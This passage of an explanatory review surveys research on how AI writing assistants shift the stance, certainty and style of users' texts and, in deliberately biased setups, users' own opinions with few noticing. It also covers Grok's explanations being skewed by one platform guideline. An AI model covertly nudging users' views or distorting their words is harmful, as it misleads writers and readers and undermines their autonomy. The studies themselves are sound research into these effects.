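These shifts don't all favour one political side. Gemma 3 12B moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. One explanation is that models prefer a positive tone. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, warns that this preference could turn an argument against something into one in favour. But a preference for a positive tone doesn't easily explain why models pushed posts against the death penalty.

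Another explanation is that the models' own opinions affect their edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement on each topic and scored the statements. The correlation between these opinions and the drift was 0.41, so the opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in drift (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Atheism was a clear exception, because the models expressed positive opinions of it but tended to push users' posts against it. A company that tested only its model's stated opinions would have expected the edits to favor atheism.

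### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis left out every post whose score crossed 0.5, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted them. This excluded the worst errors, and the table shows how often two of the models made them. The rows for gun control and the death penalty come from the task of turning arguments into posts.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
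|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Luna usually did better than Gemma, but it still appeared to reverse the stance of nearly one in five posts against feminism. A larger model isn't necessarily safer, since Qwen3 32B reversed more of these posts than the smaller Qwen3 8B. The researchers found the same general pattern when they repeated their analysis with the reversed posts included.

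Some reversals are obvious without a classifier. Llama 3.1 8B changed a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice". Ministral rewrote a sceptic's complaint that the crucifixion had only started the Dark Ages into a post that called the crucifixion a "cornerstone of hope for billions". Both writers would probably notice, but a writer could easily miss a change from "will" to "may".

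### Whether the score confuses style with stance

The classifiers learned to recognize each side from people's posts, so they may respond to style as well as opinion. If people who support feminism write more upbeat posts than people who oppose it, a cheerful edit will score as more feminist even if the opinion hasn't changed. For example, one person wrote that people kept asking about becoming a vicar and that it might happen. Gemma 3 27B added a request for prayers, and the score on atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The edited post sounds more religious, but neither version argues against atheism.

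To check their method, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and found that the scores responded to these views. As the instructions became more liberal, the edits became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump. The bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the instructions became more conservative.

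But this check can't show that a score of zero drift means no change in opinion, because the scores could rise as opinions shift and still be too high by a constant amount. To find out how much of the drift comes from polish alone, the researchers could have had human editors improve some of the same posts and scored those versions too.

Human readers have also found drift. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues. A model then wrote its own version from the person's rating of the issue, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit that version. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

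On a 100-point scale, readers rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. So an assistant could make the tenant's letter more polite while making its demands sound more radical.

The model often had only a rating or some bullet points to work from, so most of these paragraphs were not strictly edits. When it had the full paragraph, the average distortion across 20 scales was roughly half as large. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues told the models to preserve the writer's stance, but this did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

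Röttger's study found more extreme opinions, while Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference, since Röttger's participants always gave the model a position to express, but Abdulhai's participants, who wrote about money, could ask for an essay without giving one.

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) also found in *Stance Drift* that models exaggerate. They had a model write an argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and then had the same model identify the position from the text alone. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" over 99% of the time but plain "agree" only 15% of the time. Across the nine models they tested, shifts from moderate to extreme positions were one of the main kinds of error, and shifts from extreme to moderate were a minor one.

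This wasn't an editing task, and some of the errors came from reading the text rather than writing it. Still, it is encouraging that GPT-5.4's overall success rate rose from 59% to 78% when Liu and colleagues told it to check its work and let it reason for longer.

### A formula for compression and directional bias

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe an assistant's effect on a stance score *x* with a simple formula:

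*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

The number *m* is how much of the writer's own position the edit keeps. If *m* is 1, the edit leaves the writer's position unchanged. If *m* is below 1, the edit pulls every text towards *ν*, the position the assistant treats as neutral, which brings different writers' opinions closer together.

Suppose *m* is 0.8 and *ν* is 0.6. A text that scores 0.9 moves to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a text that scores 0.1 moves to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.64, which is the compression. Their average rises from 0.50 to 0.52, which is the directional bias. The lower-scoring text also moves further, by 0.10 compared with 0.06.

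If *ν* were 0.5, the two texts would move to 0.82 and 0.18, and their average would stay the same. The edits would treat the two sides equally but misrepresent both writers. A council reading the edited texts would underestimate how strongly residents felt.

The formula assumes that *m* is between 0 and 1, so it can't describe an assistant that makes both sides more extreme, which would need an *m* above 1. Röttger and Liu's findings suggest that this happens in some tasks. The formula defines compression and directional bias well, but the evidence doesn't show that assistants generally follow it.

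### How a small bias could spread

A drift of 0.02 would hardly matter in one letter. Tsirtsis and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if many people on a social network used the same assistant and read one another's edited posts. They adapted an established model of opinion change, in which people repeatedly update their view:

new view = *λ* × starting view + (1 − *λ*) × average view in the posts they read

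The weight *λ* (lambda) measures how stubborn people are. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, *λ* is 0.2, and the assistant edits every post with the values of *m* and *ν* used above. The first edit moves each post from 0.5 to 0.52. After reading the edited posts, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. They write new posts from this position, the assistant moves those up again, and reading them brings everyone to about 0.526.

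The process slows as people's starting views hold them back. It ends when another round would change nothing:

*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.8*x* + 0.12)

This gives 0.36*x* = 0.196, so the group settles near 0.544. The total shift is 0.044, a little over twice the effect of a single edit. More stubborn people would move less. If *λ* were 0.5, the group would settle near 0.517, a smaller shift than a single edit causes.

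The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users. They estimated Gemma 3 12B's effect from its actual edits instead of assuming the simple formula. When 60% of users had the model edit all their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average drift from a single round of edits. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the model's edits favoured the smaller side.

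The figure of 8.9 is the most extreme result under some of the settings tested, not a forecast. In the simulation, the chosen users accept every edit and readers take every post at face value. Real users can reject edits, and news and offline conversations also influence opinions. If the classifiers mistook some changes of style for changes of stance, the simulation multiplies that error too.

The result is most relevant to public platforms with a built-in assistant, such as LinkedIn, which offered to improve users' posts for more than two years before it withdrew the feature in 2026. Letters to a council are different, because forty tenants who write to a housing officer don't usually read one another's letters. The officer would see the drift that one edit caused in each letter, but the edited letters wouldn't keep shifting the tenants' own views.

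### One instruction in Grok's "Explain this post"

A platform's instructions can also create bias. On X, users can ask the AI model Grok to explain someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from X's published instructions. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online, five times each, with three bullet points per explanation. GPT-5.4 then classified the 1,170 resulting claims.

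For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines for a good response one at a time. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its effect would have been hard to predict from reading it.

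The audit covered posts from 2016 on one topic, and explaining a post is a different task from editing one. But its findings matter for any operator that gives an assistant house rules. If a housing charity or a landlords' association tells its assistant to "challenge official narratives", the instruction might change the stance of the assistant's writing as well as its tone. Wachter and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act don't directly address this kind of influence.

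### What the results mean for the three views

People who want the assistant to keep the user's value-laden words should also want it to keep words that show how certain the user is, such as "will" and "perhaps". Telling the models to preserve the user's meaning didn't reliably achieve this for the posts or for Röttger's paragraphs. A narrow request seems to work better, since the models changed the essays least when asked to correct only grammar.

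None of the studies told a model to replace loaded words with neutral ones, so they don't directly test the case for neutral wording. But polishing added emotional words in one study and made writers seem more extreme in another, which weakens the assumption that polishing makes a text more neutral. Argyle and colleagues' experiment with chats about gun laws is still the better evidence that an assistant can change tone without changing position. Someone who wants neutral wording would be safer asking an assistant to replace particular words than asking for a general rewrite.

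A flag on one word doesn't show users what changed elsewhere in the draft, so the assistant would have to show every change and point out the ones that make a claim stronger or weaker. For example, it could say, "I changed 'will' to 'may', which makes your warning less certain."

It is unclear whether people would act on such notes. Röttger's participants edited the model's paragraphs only 23% of the time, and general warnings that AI can distort opinions made no reliable difference. But those warnings weren't about a particular sentence, so they were much less useful than a note about "will" and "may" would be.

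### A study that would settle the matter

Most of the models in these studies were small or are now well behind the best, so researchers need to repeat the tests on current frontier models. The new tests should use letters, posts and essays by people who first recorded their opinion and how strongly they hold it. The texts should include matched pairs from opposing sides, such as a tenant's complaint and an equally forceful one from a landlord, so that any difference in how the models treat the two sides can't come from one side writing more angrily.

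Researchers should give the models several kinds of request. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), a study of how polishing affects signals such as anger and politeness, uses four that would work well: a general polish, grammar only, a more professional tone, and a polish that preserves the writer's exact tone. No request should include an expert's advice on the argument. Researchers should also test the assistants as ordinary users get them, with the company's own instructions in place.

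Human proofreaders and copyeditors should carry out the same requests, because even a careful editor will slightly shift the stance of some texts. Readers from both sides of each dispute should rate the stance of the original and edited versions without knowing who edited them. The writers should say whether each edit still expresses their opinion. Researchers should count every reversal, including those the writer would have caught.

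They should also have two separate groups of readers rate each original. A text that gets an unusually high rating from one group will tend to get a lower one from the other, even if nobody has edited it. Without this comparison, ordinary disagreement among readers could look like compression.

If the models' grammar corrections shift the stance no more than the proofreaders' do, the tenant can safely ask for a proofread. If a general polish still shifts it, the assistant should show the tenant those changes before the letter goes out. If a model shifts the stance even when it corrects only grammar, its maker should limit proofreading to marked corrections that the user approves one by one.

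## Whether writing suggestions change what the writer thinks

A tenant who approves corrections one by one controls what the letter says, but reading the corrections might still affect what the tenant believes. Researchers have found that writing suggestions can shift people's opinions, but they mostly tested assistants they had deliberately biased.

### An assistant with an opinion about social media

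Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first large experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others used an assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, and they could press Tab to accept each suggested word. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when assisting 508 of these participants, and that it is bad when assisting the other 491.

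Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Using either assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support the view that assistant promoted. The average opinion in the posts moved by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5), where the standard deviation measures how much the posts differed from one another.

In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The effect sizes for attitudes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the posts. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means the average person with an assistant was closer to its view than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The change is small, but the task took only about six minutes.

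Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants moved posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes. Most people also did much of the writing themselves, accepting no suggested words in 63% of their sentences on average.

Few people noticed the bias. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed with it.

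Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made people stick to it. They found that the assistants had slightly shifted these answers too. People who misremember their old opinion as closer to their new one would find it hard to notice that they had changed their mind.

### Two experiments on more divisive topics

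Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another used an assistant running GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that included unrelated questions to hide its purpose.

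People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's length. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. The cause of the rest is less clear, because the suggestions appeared while people were deciding what to write and the list appeared before.

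About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions still shifted. Because they chose to refuse, they may have differed from the control group to begin with, but that probably makes the finding stronger. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who refused everything probably started further from its position than average.

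In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

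The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's didn't change. This is better evidence than the social media experiment because it measured the same people twice. It also tested views on the death penalty, about which many Americans already have firm opinions. Yet roughly three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

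These experiments fall far short of showing that writing suggestions could change the result of an election, though Naaman told Science News that this might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift could fade within weeks, or repeated use could increase it. A real assistant would also have to push most of its users the same way. This is plausible, since most of the models that edited social media posts drifted in similar directions, but those drifts were accidental and mostly much weaker than a hidden instruction to argue for one side.

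### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in people's attitudes. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

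In Röttger and colleagues' study, general warnings had no reliable effect on editing, and writers remained about as likely to prefer the AI's version to their own.

One possible reason is that a general warning doesn't tell people which sentences to distrust. Someone who expects bias and then reads a reasonable argument about the Constitution can't tell how far to discount it. Correcting the bias with a message after the task is harder, because the person has already thought about the argument and perhaps built an essay on it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better beside each biased suggestion, which the experiment didn't test.

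### Reacting to suggestions instead of forming a point

*Reactive Writers* tries to explain how the suggestions influence writers. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each person's session to help them remember what they had been thinking.

The paper draws on these accounts to describe a three-step process. First, a suggestion distracts the writer from the sentence they were planning. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then decides whether they agree with the suggestion, which is easier than working out what they think. Another participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer adapts the suggestion and adds examples from their own life.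 One person deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", which weakened the claim but kept the assistant's framing.

The participants felt in control because they could reject anything they disliked, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. If an assistant kept suggesting sentences about deposits, a tenant might never mention the broken heating, even though they agreed with every word of the finished letter.

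The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, made the odds of that topic appearing in the post about four times as high. In only the text that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

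These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had typed. Someone who had already mentioned loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant still wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. This helps explain the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the data come from the same experiment.

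### Other explanations for the change of opinion

A writer can include an idea without believing it, so something else must explain why opinions change. *Reactive Writers* suggests self-persuasion, in which people find an argument more convincing when they have worked on it themselves. The other explanations in the table come from Jakesch and colleagues and from Williams-Ceci's comments to Dolan. The last column shows what each explanation would imply for a tenant who rejects a suggestion.

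| Explanation | Why the opinion changes | Does rejecting the suggestion prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The suggestion contains an argument the writer hadn't considered | No |
| Social pressure | The writer treats the assistant as an expert or wants to go along with it | Probably, if the writer feels free to refuse |
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer adjusts an opinion to match what they have written | Yes, unless they write something similar anyway |
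| Self-perception | The writer infers their opinion from what they have written | Yes, with the same exception |
| Biased scanning | One side's points come to mind more easily | No |
| Self-persuasion | The writer develops the suggested idea and finds it convincing | Only if they also stop developing it |

New information can't be the whole explanation, because people who read the same arguments as a list changed their views less. The posts about social media also leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas the effect of a series of good arguments should grow as people read more of them. There is some evidence for social pressure as an explanation, since most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable. But Jakesch and colleagues found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to comply.

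Dissonance and self-perception both depend on what people wrote, so they don't easily explain why people who accepted no suggestions also changed their minds. They could still be right if the suggestions affected what those people typed, as the analysis of topics suggests. A difficulty for self-persuasion is that some of the people interviewed argued against suggestions they disliked, which should have strengthened the opinions they already had. Biased scanning best fits the people who refused every suggestion, but Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause.

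### From whole arguments to single words

The assistants in these experiments offered arguments, whereas a proofread that suggests "has not returned" gives the writer no reason to think the landlord is honest. Length may also matter, since *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

The timing also differs, because autocomplete interrupts people while they are forming a point, and a tenant who asks for a proofread has already made one. Naaman relies on this difference when he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. The tenant also has first-hand experience of the landlord, whereas most people who write about fracking have no first-hand experience of it.

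Baumler and Daumé tested single-word suggestions, though in fiction. They analysed stories by 414 people, most of whom had a phone keyboard that suggested the next word. Without suggestions, people wrote roughly fifteen stories with a male president for every one with a female president. When the keyboard suggested words that made the president a woman, the ratio fell to about 2.4 to 1. Suggestions that fitted the stereotype made no significant difference.

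So single words can change what people write, but participants also rejected many suggested words that didn't match the character they had in mind. A tenant who is sure that the landlord is a thief might also reject "has not returned". The experiment can't show whether the suggestions changed anyone's beliefs about women, because its survey of beliefs was meant only to estimate what participants already thought. Before the survey, they watched a minute of kitten videos to reduce any effect of the suggestions.

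*Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality* (2019) didn't involve AI, but it comes closer to testing whether a word can affect the person who uses it. It reports three survey experiments on gender-neutral pronouns. Using such a pronoun made men less prominent in people's minds, and this went with more favourable attitudes towards women and LGBT people in public life. If a pronoun can do that, writing "illegal alien" or "undocumented immigrant" might also affect the writer. But pronouns may be a special case, because they affect whether people imagine a man.

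The best evidence on an assistant not set to take a side comes from Argyle and colleagues' experiment with chats about gun laws. Participants answered the same questions about gun laws before and after the chat, and the assistant's suggestions changed their opinions no more than an ordinary chat did. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because participants saw at most four sets of suggestions and only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length.

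That assistant also worked more like an editor than like autocomplete, because people finished each message before they saw any alternatives. Its suggestions were less biased than those in the other experiments and came later, and either difference could explain why opinions didn't move. To separate the two, researchers could show people a biased rewording of a message they had already written. They could also test the tenant's case by suggesting that some people replace "stole" with "has not returned", leaving others' letters alone, and asking everyone a month later whether they think the landlord was dishonest.

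### Consequences for keeping, replacing and flagging words

People who want assistants to keep the user's words can be most confident that a word was the user's choice if the user wrote it before seeing any suggestion. *Reactive Writers* recommends showing suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is clear, and moving those that could change the topic or stance to a sidebar. By that standard, an assistant could complete a tenant's "depos" as "deposits", but after "Our" it should wait for the tenant to choose between "landlord" and "slumlord".

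Defenders of neutral wording can't assume that a milder word affects only the reader, though some might welcome an effect on the writer. A tenant who becomes less sure about "stole" may be closer to the truth, since tenants often can't know whether a landlord acted honestly. But if the landlord has admitted inventing the damage, the milder word could weaken a justified belief, and the assistant usually doesn't know which situation the tenant is in. This risk is a reason for caution and more research, but it isn't a decisive objection to neutral wording, because nobody has shown that swapping one word changes what the writer thinks.

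Flags do a different job from the warnings, so the warnings' failure doesn't show that flags would fail too. People warned about the assistant's bias have to resist an influence that most of them can't see. A flag on "stole" gives the tenant a fact about their own word, which they can check or ignore. If the tenant learns that theft requires dishonesty and decides that the landlord made an honest mistake, the flag has changed their opinion by openly giving them a relevant reason.

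If an assistant flagged one side's accusations more readily than the other's, a notice admitting the bias probably wouldn't correct the effect on what writers think. The company would have to fix how the assistant flags accusations.

Some people changed their minds without accepting any of the suggested words, so rejecting a phrase may not cancel its effect. This is another reason to offer a replacement only when the tenant asks for one. The assistant can then offer phrases of different strengths, such as "has not returned" and "kept without any right to", so that neither looks like the default.

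## Whether assistance makes different writers sound alike

An assistant that offers phrases of different strengths gives a tenant a real choice. But if most tenants choose the same phrase, a housing officer with forty complaints may struggle to tell the letters apart.

Homogenisation means that texts by different writers become more alike. It differs from compression, because letters from tenants and landlords can become more alike in phrasing while the writers still disagree just as strongly. Most studies of AI rewriting find some homogenisation, but the amount depends heavily on how much the assistant changes the text.

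### How researchers measure homogenisation

The most direct method compares texts in pairs. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, score an essay by its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic:

hom(*d*) = [sim(*d*, *d*₁) + … + sim(*d*, *d*ₙ₋₁)] / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of essays on the topic, and sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on shared sequences of words or on embeddings. If a tenant's letter has a similarity of 0.2 to one neighbour's letter and 0.4 to another's, its score is 0.3.

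Researchers also measure how varied a collection's vocabulary is by dividing the number of different words or phrases in it by the total number. If forty letters all begin "I am writing to express my concern", the phrase adds forty to the total but only one to the number of different phrases. The count has to cover the whole collection, because an edit can make each letter's vocabulary more varied while making the letters more alike.

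A third method tests whether a reader or a computer program can still tell who wrote a text after an AI model has rewritten it. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs on people's unaided writing, then tested whether the programs could identify who wrote other texts, before and after rewriting. On personal blogs by 50 people, one program named the right person about 82% of the time before a heavy rewrite and 15% afterwards. On news articles, its accuracy fell by only one percentage point, because each journalist covered a fixed subject that still identified them. Similarly, a housing officer might recognise which tenant sent a polished letter because it mentions a broken boiler, even if nothing in the style identified the tenant.

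### Early findings on essays and stories

Padmakumar and He had 38 experienced writers produce 300 short opinion essays, a third alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone. When the researchers reduced each essay to its main points, the average similarity score was 0.166 with InstructGPT and 0.154 without assistance. Under one way of grouping the points, 88% were distinct with InstructGPT, compared with 94% without assistance.

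GPT-3 made no significant difference, although it supplied about as much of the text. The sentences people typed themselves didn't become more alike with either model. So sharing a tool doesn't necessarily make writers sound the same, and how a company trains the model seems to matter.

In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by people who could request up to five ideas 8% more novel than stories by unaided writers, but the stories in that group were also more similar to one another. The increase in similarity was about 9% of the range of similarity scores among unaided stories, which is noticeable but far from making every story the same.

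*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same assistant and not from the technology itself.

### Indian and American writers

Autocomplete can also make one group of writers sound more like another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. They randomly assigned some people in each group to get suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, while the rest wrote unaided. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

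The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would have scored on the assisted emails by always guessing "Indian". The email tasks weren't about food or festivals, so the suggestions probably affected people's style as well as their choice of subject.

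The assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar doesn't explain the result. But some cultural detail disappeared. An Indian participant writing about the festival of Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but ended with "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday.

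Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pushed Indians towards American styles more than they pushed Americans towards Indian ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. With assistance, Indians wrote more like unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans wrote more like unaided Indians by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the analysis treated every pair of texts as independent although each writer appeared in many pairs. Indians also took more of their text from the assistant (53%, against 42% for Americans), which may explain some of the difference. The researchers argue that this heavier use is part of the finding, which is true for a company that wants to know how its product affects Indian users.

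### What rewriting does to clues about the author

A tenant who pastes in a finished letter has already chosen the details and most of the words. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts that people had written. They report that the variation in complexity between texts, based on vocabulary and sentence structure, fell by 21% to 50%. There were exceptions, such as abstracts of computer science papers, which became, if anything, more varied when Llama 3 was asked to improve their syntax and grammar.

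They also trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from their original writing, then tested the classifiers on the rewritten versions. For political affiliation, they used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. The classifiers' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Random guessing would score 0.490, so rewriting removed about two-fifths of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. Clues to age, gender, personality, empathy and moral values also became weaker.

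Most of the new errors about affiliation misclassified Republicans as Democrats (*d* = 1.35, a large effect). This resembles directional bias, but the classifiers measured whose speeches a text resembled, not the opinion it expressed. The speeches date back to the 1870s, and both parties have changed so much since then that sounding like a Democrat has no fixed political meaning. Even so, a Republican writing to a legislator would have good reason to object if human readers made the same mistake, which the study didn't test.

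Outside the laboratory, Sourati and colleagues found that the complexity of Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts varied less after ChatGPT's release. Other changes in those years could have contributed, and the decline in variation among the abstracts had started before the release.

A letter rewritten by an assistant may not sound like a chatbot's own work. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with texts written from scratch by people or AI models. The models' own texts had a much more varied vocabulary than people's, but editing increased variety only slightly. Editing also made the distribution of words less even, although a more even distribution is typical of AI writing. Someone checking letters for the usual signs of AI writing could easily miss that an assistant had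 edited them.

### Personal stories become more reflective

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested newer models on texts closer to a tenant's account of a bad winter. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person stories from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. The request was to improve the story, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

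Van Nuenen measured 13 stylistic features, and all three models shifted each one in the same direction when asked simply to improve the stories. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%. The stories became more alike, even though each used a wider range of words. A program that compared each rewrite's style with the 300 originals identified the correct original 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4, 1.7% for Claude and 1.0% for Gemini, against 0.3% by chance.

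The way people told their stories changed too. Reflective phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common (*d* = 0.49), and clauses reporting actions or perceptions became less common (*d* = −0.31). The models also used words such as "because" less often and abstract nouns such as "situation" more often.

These shifts are moderate, but they would weaken a complaint. A tenant might write, "He turned off the boiler on 3 October and I slept in my coat." If an assistant changed this to "Looking back, the heating situation was deeply distressing", the officer would lose the date and the accusation, which the council could investigate.

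Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the average change across the 13 features by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. Most features still moved in the same direction, although GPT and Claude stopped removing contractions and began adding a few. Accounts of action barely fell (*d* = −0.01), but reflective framing still increased. In one story, the writer saw that a stranger online was calling themselves "disgusting trash" and messaged to check on them. Claude added "Something inside me shifted" despite the instruction to preserve the writer's voice.

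Van Nuenen didn't test a grammar-only request or ask people whether they noticed the changes. In Malik and Awan's study, correcting only grammar and spelling removed much less of the style that identifies an author than a heavy rewrite did. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice didn't prevent most of the loss from rewriting.

### Which differences matter to a reader

Some homogenisation is useful. If ten tenants misspell "deposit" in ten ways, correcting the spelling makes their letters more alike and easier to read. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* therefore asks whether a reader can still judge the sender's state, such as how hostile or distressed the sender is, after an LLM polishes the text.

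The study used messages that people had already rated for six signals. A trained model estimated each signal from the original message and again from the polished one. Retention compares how well the two sets of estimates match the human ratings:

retention = correlation for polished messages / correlation for original messages

For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 for the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B had polished them. Retention was therefore 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%. It can exceed 100% if the correlation is slightly higher for the polished messages. Irony needed a different measure of accuracy because people had labelled it only as present or absent.

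As a control, the researchers translated every message into German and back with a program that was not told to improve the writing. If rewording alone destroyed the signals, back-translation should have destroyed them too. The table shows retention after back-translation and after polishing by three of the models, along with the share of the original tokens (words and word fragments) that each changed.

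| Signal | Qwen3-14B (10% changed) | Back-translation (21%) | Qwen2.5-7B (25%) | Llama-3.1-8B (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion intensity | 98% | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| Politeness | 97% | 89% | 90% | 67% |
| Toxicity | 94% | 92% | 76% | 42% |
| Irony | 101% | 97% | 100% | 101% |
| Empathy | 105% | 100% | 108% | 95% |
| Distress | 101% | 98% | 98% | 86% |

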